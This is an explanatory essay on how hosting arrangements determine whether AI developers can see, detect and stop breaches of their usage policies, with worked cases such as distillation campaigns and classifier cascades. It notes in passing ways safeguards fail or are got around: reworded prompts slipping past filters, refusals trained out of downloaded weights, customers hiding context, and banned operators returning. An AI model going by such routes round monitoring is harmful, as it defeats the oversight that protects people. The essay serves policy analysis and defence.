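# How deployment architecture limits the enforcement of AI usage policies

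## Who runs the model, who uses it and who can enforce the rules

In a usage policy, the company that trained an AI model (its developer) lists what people may not do with it. Most large developers publish one, often called an "acceptable use policy", and customers accept it when they sign up. Whether anyone can enforce a particular rule depends heavily on whose computers run the model.

Usage policies prohibit some uses and attach conditions to others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to develop or operate software for targeting or firing weapons, or to track a person's movements or communications without consent. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this version to November 12, 2026. Under the same policy, an insurer may ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend the outcome of a claim, but a qualified person must review the recommendation before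 the insurer acts on it, unless the insurer is simply paying the claim. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit political campaigning and allow national security, intelligence and police work only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation appeared in 26 of the policies, but weapons and surveillance appeared in only seven each. Twelve of the developers published the weights of their main models, so many of these rules covered models that other people could run on their own machines.

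Some customers also operate under terms that differ from the published policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and the terms for military use led to its public dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to particular partners. Anyone judging whether a rule can be enforced against a customer must first find out whether it applies to that customer.

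### How a rule binds a customer

A list of prohibited uses on a website does not bind anyone by itself. Klyman explains that developers make it binding by writing it into their terms of service or into the copyright licence that comes with a model. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish alongside a model, may also name unsuitable uses, but it is not an enforceable contract.

Individuals accept Anthropic's usage policy simply by using the service, because the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include it. Businesses take on more obligations under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. A customer must not break OpenAI's policies or let its users break them, and it is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through an application it has built. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person,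 and may step in itself if the customer does not act promptly. If the customer breaks them, OpenAI may suspend the whole service. The customer must also cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sues over forbidden use, and the agreement's general cap on damages does not apply to this obligation. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers who purchase through a reseller also require the agency and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

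The contract usually refers to the policy as a separate document because, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains, a provider can change a policy alone, but changing the contract takes both parties. The policy's version date matters because its terms can change while the contract stays the same.

### The path of a request

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI application whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe. The handler knows why the question came up and what will happen to the answer, but nobody who receives the request after that knows these things unless someone tells them.

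The application belongs to an intermediary, a company between the developer and the end user that builds on a model or resells access to it. Its software can identify which handler has logged in. It adds standing instructions to the question, and perhaps the text of the insurance policy, then sends everything through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The request includes a key that identifies the intermediary's account, but it need not include the handler's name, so from this point on thousands of handlers at dozens of insurers can look like one customer.

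The host, at the far end of the API, is whoever operates the computers that run the model. It checks the API key, counts usage for billing and ordinarily has the full text of the request in its machines' memory. It may put the text through a classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. Then it runs the text through the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the answer returns along the same path as the request. Producing an answer does not change the weights, so a record of the exchange exists only if a company along that path keeps one.

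The developer's place on this path depends on where the intermediary bought access. If it bought access directly from the developer, the developer is the host and holds everything a host holds. If it bought access through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, the developer is not on the path. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates, with one account per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic, for example, does not receive the questions that people put to Claude through Bedrock.

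The rule about insurance claims is broken if the application recommends refusing a claim and the insurer acts on that recommendation before a qualified person has reviewed it. Any review happens in the insurer's office, after the recommendation has left everyone else's machines.

### Visibility, monitoring and control

Visibility is access to evidence of use: requests and answers, account details, or traffic and billing records. Monitoring means examining that evidence for violations, by machine or by people. Control is the ability to act on a violation by blocking a request, limiting or closing an account, or changing or withdrawing the model. A company can have any one of these without the others, though discussions of enforcement tend to treat them as one thing.

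A firm that stores an application's logs under contract has only visibility. It holds every conversation but does not read them and has no say over anyone's account. Outside reviewers who judge excerpts stripped of names do monitoring. They depend on another party's visibility to get the excerpts, and they can neither look up nor close the account behind an excerpt. A developer whose software stops working when its licence key expires can have control alone, since it can decline to renew the key without knowing what the customer did with the software. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses this option for AI models.

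Real contracts come close to that last case. Under the terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers using Claude on Vertex AI, a Google cloud platform, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's use, but no prompts or outputs. It could still require Google to suspend a customer that it reasonably believed was breaking the policy, and the customer had to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. These terms date from March 2024, and newer ones may differ. Volume figures gave Anthropic only limited visibility. A sudden jump might prompt it to ask a question, but wouldn't show whether the customer was running a surveillance tool or a translation service.

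A host can also choose to limit what it can see of how its model is used. Under zero data retention, the host does not store requests and answers after processing them, though the exact terms differ between companies. A classifier can still block a request during processing, but the host cannot review it later.

### Refusals, safety stacks and contracts

A developer has three quite different means of holding users to its rules, and they fail in different circumstances.

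A developer can train the model to refuse. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its 2023 model, which describes reducing the amount of erotic text in the training data and then fine-tuning the model (training it further) to turn down direct requests for illicit advice. These refusals are part of the weights, so they remain in copies that run on a laptop or a military network with no outside connection. But anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals out. And the model can base a refusal only on what it receives. A request to draft a letter refusing an insurance claim can look the same to Claude whether or not a qualified person will read the letter, so training can do little to enforce a rule that requires such a reader.

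A developer or host can run a safety stack around the model, made up of classifiers, filters and procedures that check requests and answers from outside. Copying the model's weights to another machine does not copy the stack, so it works only where someone runs it. Because the stack is separate from the model, its operator can set it differently for different customers. Anthropic, for example, lets customers in certain high-risk fields apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic also cautions that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the number of blocked requests is not a reliable count of violations. TechTarget notes that carefully phrased prompts can also get past filters, and that waiting for human review can make the response to a violation less effective.

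Of the three, only the contract covers what a customer does after receiving the model's answer, so it can require a human reviewer or forbid a purpose that no single request reveals. It can be enforced only if someone discovers a breach, which may happen through monitoring, a disgruntled employee, a journalist or a lawsuit. It is hard to say how often this happens. Klyman judged usage policies difficult to enforce in practice and found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

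### Where the idea of control by hosting came from

Around 2020, people who worried about the misuse of AI models mostly argued about which code and weights to release. In a 2022 chapter, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, reframed the question by treating a file of weights as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the file gives people both. If a developer instead keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests through an interface, people can use the tool without getting the information. Shevlane called this structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

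He argued against relying on selective publication on the grounds that no partial disclosure allows only good uses. Microsoft researchers had tried a similar approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate anything without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Information is also hard to control because its owner cannot take it back and its recipients can pass it on.

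Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two kinds. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what, while controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the controls on use. He did not think the developer strictly had to host the model for either kind to work. Researchers had proposed models that perform well only with a secret key, and models so sensitive to changes in their weights that fine-tuning ruins them. Still, he called structured access on users' own hardware "an uphill struggle", partly because the developer cannot directly monitor use there. Some products need the model to run on the device itself, which is known as edge deployment. A self-driving car, for example, has to run its model on board because it cannot count on an internet connection.

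The main working example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API instead of releasing the weights. OpenAI sorted applications into generally safe, disallowed and case-by-case, and approved them individually. According to the changelog in OpenAI's policies, in October 2022 the company stopped making application builders wait for approval, and on November 9 it replaced application registration with automated and manual monitoring. Enforcement then depended less on vetting customers in advance and more on seeing what they did. The current policies again require prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

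One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, but this was a proposal, and in the contracts described above the developer still writes the rules. He added that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it, which seems logically right to me.

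### The main ways to supply a model

In Shevlane's main examples, the same company develops and hosts the model. Often someone else hosts it, and that host then holds the powers he described.

| How the customer gets the model | Who sees requests and answers | Who monitors | Who can cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform | Usually the cloud company; the developer may get usage figures | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company, sometimes at the developer's demand |
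| Intermediary | The intermediary, which knows its users; the host behind it, which may know only the intermediary's account | Either or both | The intermediary, for one user; the host, for the intermediary's whole account |
| Isolated network | The network's operator | The operator, if anyone | The operator |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs them | Nobody, unless that person chooses to | Nobody from a distance |

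More than one row can apply to the same case. The claims handler's question went through an intermediary and then a cloud platform, so there were two companies between the developer and the person the rule was meant for.

Arrangements vary most within the cloud row. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may look for violations of the model developers' policies as well as its own, and may suspend a customer. It retains some traffic for certain models and does not share it with their developers. Microsoft Foundry is also a cloud marketplace, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic itself operates, on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. Knowing which company bills the customer is therefore not enough to identify the host.

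An isolated network is cut off from the internet, so nothing reaches the developer unless the operator carries it out. According to the news site Parameter, an Anthropic representative said in the litigation over the Pentagon dispute that the company had no technical means to disable a model remotely, alter it or monitor its military use. Anyone may download open weights, though the licence still formally binds the user. The developer can terminate the licence, but the file stays on the user's disk and keeps working.

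## What evidence a breach of each rule would leave

Nobody can enforce a rule if breaking it leaves no evidence. Before looking at who can see what in a given deployment, an assessor therefore has to identify what evidence a customer's breach would leave that wouldn't otherwise exist, and who would have it.

A breach of the rule on insurance claims would leave a refusal letter and a claims file, kept by the insurer, with no sign of a qualified person's review. A breach of the ban on malware (software written to damage or break into computers) would leave a request for malicious code and the code that came back, both of which pass through the host's machines. Anthropic's policy contains both rules, but a developer could catch most breaches of the malware rule while missing nearly every breach of the insurance rule.

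The table sorts rules by where the evidence lies, with one current rule of each kind.

| Where the evidence lies | A current rule | What a breach leaves |
|---|---|---|
| In a single request | Anthropic: no creating malware | The request and the code |
| In a pattern across requests or accounts | Anthropic: no training other models on Claude's answers without permission | Thousands of similar requests, often from linked accounts |
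| In the user's identity or location | Anthropic: no access for companies controlled from unsupported regions | Ownership records, payment details, network addresses |
| Outside the text | OpenAI: no use of force without appropriate human judgment | Whatever record exists of what people did |

### A request for malware

Anthropic forbids users to "create or distribute malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code". If someone asks Claude for a program that encrypts a company's files and demands payment, the request contains most of the evidence. A classifier can score the request, a person can read it, and an engineer can test the code in the answer.

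Even here, the text may not show whether the user broke the rule, because the same part of the policy allows lawful security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test. A tester hired by a company to attack its network may type the same words as a criminal, and a criminal can falsely claim to have the owner's permission.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the harder example of a phishing email, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money but can look identical to a harmless email. A message asking staff to log in and confirm their details is routine if the personnel department sends it and fraud if a stranger does. Evidence that someone has broken a ban on phishing therefore often lies in who sends the email and to whom, rather than in any single request.

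### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities this way. Anthropic attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

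Anthropic published an approximation of one of the prompts. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete, transparent reasoning, a request any bank might make. The breach became visible only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

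Breaches of other rules can also be impossible to identify from a single interaction. When a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, the user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with false clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al.) uses this example to explain why scoring interactions one at a time misses some harms. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations, reports coordinated misuse that was "invisible at the individual conversation level".

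Detecting a pattern of misuse requires someone to have enough of the relevant records in one place. The resellers behind the distillation campaigns spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, and mixed it with unrelated customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reviewer with the complete log of a single account might have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies, which partly makes up for each company having only some of the evidence.

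### A subsidiary with a foreign owner

Anthropic does not allow use of its services from certain countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* bind business customers to the regional policy.

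Suppose an accounting firm that is 60% owned by a company in Shanghai operates in a country where Anthropic sells Claude. The firm asks Claude to reconcile two spreadsheets. No number of requests like this would reveal a breach, and the firm's network address would correctly place it in a permitted country. The evidence is in company registers and shareholder agreements, so the developer depends on identity checks or on an investigation that starts for some other reason.

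Traffic sometimes reveals who a user is. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Those enormous campaigns gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but it has no such reason to investigate the accounting firm.

### A decision to use force

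In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI declines to support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". People must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but they do not have to decide on every action the system takes. Their judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

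Even a developer who could read every request and answer in such a system, with a classifier that never misread a word, couldn't tell whether a person had properly reviewed a list of targets. The log might contain a ranked list followed by a line stating that an officer approved it at 14:02. From that line, the developer couldn't tell whether the officer examined the targets or had time to, and software could have written it automatically. OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the capacity to assess it. Reading more of the log wouldn't help, because the officer's thinking never passed through the model.

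Air Force Times reported that a targeting system using Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes in the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't by itself show that review was rushed, because many officers could have worked in parallel or reviewed targets before the campaign began.

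One set of coordinates reportedly relied on old intelligence that did not show a school there. Inquiries came to focus on whether a human had verified that target, and Air Force Times reported that there was still no official explanation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that US Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but that it was unclear whether anyone had done an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

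Sometimes even the customer lacks the evidence. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, asked about a man whom US forces unintentionally killed in strikes in February 2024. An American official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. A military spokesperson now says the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If that is right, an auditor with full access to the military's files couldn't establish whether an AI rule applied to those strikes, let alone whether someone broke it.

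Rules on surveillance depend on outside facts too. A file of phone records may not show whether the people in it are Americans. A warrant number in a prompt doesn't prove that a judge issued one. The user may not know either. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records the company's concern that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

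### How much context the text contains

One reply is that these examples underestimate what a host receives. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with other software, leaves much more evidence than a question and an answer. Its requests may include a system prompt (the standing instructions from the application), whole files, and tool calls (the model's instructions to other programs, such as to send an email or search a database). A system prompt written for a police department's analysts reveals who the users are and roughly what they want.

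Anthropic already uses this material. The monitoring method that Sumers and colleagues describe first summarises each interaction, including the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although nobody had put that on its list of harms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to estimate how much autonomy people give agents and whether the agents' actions are risky, so traffic can evidently reveal something about human supervision.

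Suppose an insurer's application gives Claude a tool that sends decision letters. If Claude recommends refusing a claim and calls the tool in the same second, the log shows that nobody reviewed the recommendation. It is much harder to show that a review took place, because if two hours pass before the letter goes out, a claims handler may have studied the file or the letter may have sat in a queue. If the insurer's own software sends the letters, the log ends at the recommendation.

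A customer with something to hide can also hide the context from the model by removing the system prompt, renaming the files and passing the answers to a separate program, so context exposes careless customers more often than determined ones. Anthropic concluded from its study that effective oversight of agents will need new infrastructure for monitoring them after deployment.

### The chance that someone stops a breach

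A short formula combines these obstacles:

**chance a breach is stopped = P(seen) × P(recognised, if seen) × P(stopped in time, if recognised)**

P(seen) is the probability that the company enforcing the rule has access to a record of the use. P(recognised, if seen) is the probability that it then identifies the use as a breach, and P(stopped in time, if recognised) is the probability that it acts before the harm is done. The three factors correspond to visibility, monitoring and control. They multiply because each factor after the first applies only when the previous step has succeeded.

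Take 1,000 requests for malware on a service that the developer runs itself. The numbers here are invented, and real classifier error rates vary by model and by rule. The developer receives all 1,000 requests, so the first factor is 1. Its classifier recognises 900 of them (0.9), and the system blocks 855 of those before the user gets any code (0.95):

1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

Of the 145 requests that succeed, the classifier missed 100 and the system blocked 45 too late.

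If the same model runs on a network from which the developer receives nothing, the first factor is 0, and so is the product, whatever the rule and however good the classifier. Anthropic was close to this position with the Pentagon, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California called its usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

A rule whose evidence lies outside the text can score almost as badly on the developer's own service. The developer sees every request, but suppose it can recognise a missing human review in only 5% of cases. The result is 1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or fewer than one breach in twenty. Keeping more logs would not raise that figure much, because the developer already has the text.

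An assessor should work out the product separately for each company on the request's path, because a cloud company may see what the developer cannot. What counts as "in time" also depends on the rule. A strike has to be detected before it happens, but a developer that interrupts a distillation campaign halfway still keeps the copier from getting the other half. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, though the campaign ran to more than 13 million exchanges.

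The formula doesn't account for the model's own refusals, though a model may refuse to write malware even on a network that nobody monitors. It also leaves out customers who obey a rule that nobody could catch them breaking. Klyman expected most companies to comply even with the licences on downloaded models, because of the legal risk. Nor does the formula include legitimate users whom a host blocks by mistake, so a host that blocked every request would get a perfect score.

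### How wording changes what a developer can enforce

Two rules against the same harm can require different evidence. Klyman found that in 2024 the research institute AI2 specifically prohibited "military surveillance", while Google prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. OpenAI now prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as recognising faces on a live camera feed. An assessor needs to know who the user is to apply AI2's rule. For Google's rule, the assessor needs to know whether the people being tracked or monitored consented. A host might recognise a breach of OpenAI's rule from the traffic itself, if it included live images with instructions to identify the people in them.

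**A ban on an action** is usually the easiest to enforce, because whoever reads the request can often tell whether the user broke the rule. An exact threshold helps if the enforcer can measure it. AI21 Labs, another developer in Klyman's comparison, barred customers from automatically posting its model's text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. AI21 saw only the text, so it couldn't count a site's visitors as the site's operator could.

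Banning an action outright also blocks people with good reasons for it, so developers add exceptions, which often depend on facts outside the text. Anthropic, for example, makes an exception for authorised security testing. Its Cyber Verification Program makes this exception easier to apply, because Anthropic can assess the applicant instead of guessing from each prompt.

**A ban on a purpose** doesn't restrict legitimate users but is harder to apply. Anthropic forbids unmasking anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but it has to infer the user's purpose. OpenAI's rule on national security and police work requires prior approval, which removes some of the guessing because OpenAI can check its records to see whether it approved a customer. Those records won't show whether the customer has kept to the approved use.

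Broader wording can make a rule harder to enforce. Under OpenAI's November 2026 policy, the ban on training competing models also applies when a customer collects answers through ordinary use and only later supplies them for training. This closes a loophole, but no breach has occurred when the customer sends the requests, so the evidence appears later, in another company's training data.

Whether a rule covers actions or purposes, the developer makes the first decision and can close an account on weak evidence. Anthropic may suspend a customer it suspects of a violation. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people, though users can appeal to the company. A court would probably require stronger evidence, but Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sought money or an injunction for a breach of these terms.

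**A ban on "unlawful" use** appeared in all 30 policies that Klyman compared. It covers new offences without redrafting, but legislatures and courts decide what it prohibits. A developer can suspend a customer whose conduct it thinks is illegal. Until a court rules, however, the customer can rely on its own lawyers' opinion. If the customer is a government body, those lawyers work for the institution whose conduct is in question.

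The Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic that permitted "all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic replied that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an AI that searches every message in a huge database and assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which the article considers lawful at present. If so, a developer that watched the whole search would see no breach of a ban on unlawful use. For the search to count as a breach, the developer would need a separate prohibition, like the one on mass domestic surveillance that OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists among the company's red lines.

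There is a serious case for leaving such decisions to the law. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. This argument is about who should have the power to decide, so it applies even where a developer could enforce a stricter rule.

A developer can also write rules whose breach outsiders would notice. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, and anyone who opens the chat can check. If Claude controls machinery without human approval and the machinery could injure someone, it must stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. An inspector can test that by cutting the connection. If evidence stays on the customer's premises, the contract can give the developer a right to ask for information,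 as the Vertex AI terms did and Anthropic's *K12 terms* for schools do. A similar clause in an insurer's contract would let the developer ask for records of who reviewed each claim, if the insurer kept any.

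## Monitoring on a service the developer runs itself

A developer has its best chance of enforcing a rule when customers use the model on the developer's own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude's website. P(seen), the chance that the developer has a record of the use, is then 1 or close to 1 for any rule whose violations are visible in the traffic. The developer still has to find those violations among millions of ordinary requests and act on them in time.

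### From sign-up to a closed account

A developer starts collecting evidence before a customer's first request, because a new customer leaves an email address, a network address and, for paid use, a payment method. These details rarely show what the customer intends, but they help the developer connect accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on investigations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account that drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block the work, which focused on weakening a virus. But someone had opened the account with a randomly generated email address, and the operator logged in through relay servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. The operator turned out to be a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

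Classifiers check conversations as they happen. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several at once, each a Claude model instructed or specially trained to detect one type of violation. A separate program computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools and adds that the company acts on reports from users and outsiders.

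If a classifier's score crosses a threshold, the system can stop the answer. Unless the customer has zero data retention, the service also stores the exchange, so other programs can later examine it alongside the rest of the account's activity.

People usually get involved once content has been flagged. OpenAI's staff may review it and decide how to respond. Anthropic has a dedicated team for serious cases, described on its *Threat Intelligence* page. The team's investigators establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use their findings to improve the classifiers, and may share those findings with governments.

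The mildest response to a violation is a warning, but the developer can also limit or close the account. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations when choosing a response. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal. A user whose Claude account has been closed must log in to it to reach Anthropic's appeal form.

Developers also report some cases to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), and OpenAI sent 126,597 (*Trust & transparency*). More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which checks files against a database of previously identified material. No such database exists for threats of violence, so a person has to judge them.

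### Why a single classifier is not enough

Nearly all requests to a large service are innocent, which makes monitoring much harder than a classifier's accuracy suggests. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 50 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 breaks a particular rule, for a total of 500 violations. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests would flag 475 violations and about 50,000 innocent requests each day. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

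Now suppose a second, more careful classifier checks only the flagged requests. It keeps 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Violations | Innocent requests | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 500 | 49,999,500 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 475 | about 50,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second classifier | about 430 | about 500 | 46% |

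The second classifier makes human review feasible. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the first classifier alone creates about 4,200 hours of reading a day, enough for more than 500 people on eight-hour shifts. With the second classifier, ten people can review the remaining flags, and they read the conversations of 500 innocent users instead of 50,000. But the service misses about 70 violations a day instead of 25.

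This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both mistake a network engineer's questions for a hacker's, the second will also flag far more than 1% of the first one's false alarms.

Even with two stages, rarer violations are hard to find among the false alarms. If only 1 request in 10 million breaks the rule, the service receives five violations a day and the pipeline passes about four of them to reviewers, still mixed with 500 false alarms. Reviewers then read more than 100 innocent conversations for each real violation. The most serious misuse may well be this rare, so a developer may need other information, such as the account's history, to decide which flags to read first.

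### What real-time classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers designed to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's measurements, they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

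*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that reduces computation by splitting the work between two stages. The first is a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. That classifier examines the question and answer together, and the system then combines its score with the probe's.

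Running one such classifier over all traffic took 50% more compute than the team's version of the earlier system, while the new arrangement took only 3.5% as much compute as that version. According to Anthropic, the new arrangement adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is low enough that compute is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked.

In December 2025, the team tried the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" deployment, where it scored requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. On a service with 50 million daily requests, those rates would mean 2.75 million second checks and 25,000 refusals a day. The 0.05% includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-alarm rate, but violations are so rare that most of the flags are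 probably mistakes.

A developer needs stronger evidence for each harsher response, even when the same classifier initially flagged the activity. Twenty-five thousand mistakes a day may be tolerable if each one only blocks a single answer. Closing 25,000 accounts on the same evidence would be hard to defend, and reporting their owners to the police would be even harder.

The number of violations the system misses is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues invited testers to try to make the system answer eight forbidden questions. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure what share of real violations the system catches. The results also don't carry over to rules on surveillance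 or insurance claims, where the text contains much less of the evidence of a violation.

Even in biology, some of the evidence is not in the text. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The classifier allowed most of this work by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can separate beneficial work from harmful work when the two look the same, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

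### Looking for patterns without reading every conversation

Some schemes, like the distillation campaigns, can be detected only by looking across many conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps that advertised real people. The personas had talked to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary roleplay, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged for messages.

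Having staff browse stored conversations to find such schemes would expose many private ones. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, was an early attempt to avoid this. Claude first summarised each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and Claude described each group. The system discarded groups that were too small, since a description of three people's conversations might identify them. Analysts could then see, without opening the conversations, that many accounts were doing much the same thing. In one case, this revealed a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines.

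This protection also limits enforcement, because discarding small groups removes lone users with unusual and dangerous projects from the analysis. This kind of analysis can find a spam network but will probably miss a single would-be poisoner, so Clio could supplement the classifiers but not replace them.

Later methods made it easier to examine individual cases. The method of Sumers and colleagues lets a reviewer trace a suspicious pattern to the interactions behind it. By 2026 Anthropic was also searching for particular kinds of users. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. A search like this works only on records the developer has kept, and Anthropic now lists data retention among the things it needs to offer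 advanced biology safely.

### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research can help produce vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

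The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but reviewers kept investigating because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Before the end of May, Anthropic had banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and alerted government authorities and other AI developers.

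The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

The block took effect immediately and the investigation took less than a month, which is fast by most regulators' standards. But the bans kept the operator out for only a few days. A developer can refuse a request much more reliably than it can exclude a determined person, so anyone assessing a rule should ask whether it requires refusing requests or excluding people.

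Closing an account also doesn't undo the help a user has already received. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped his work with Claude, but the system already ran on the agency's own computers with a different model. In another case, Anthropic first learned of a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from outside researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

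Anthropic chose which cases to publish and says they are not typical misuse. The cases show what its investigators can do, but not how often they succeed.

### A flagged account and a school shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it, because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

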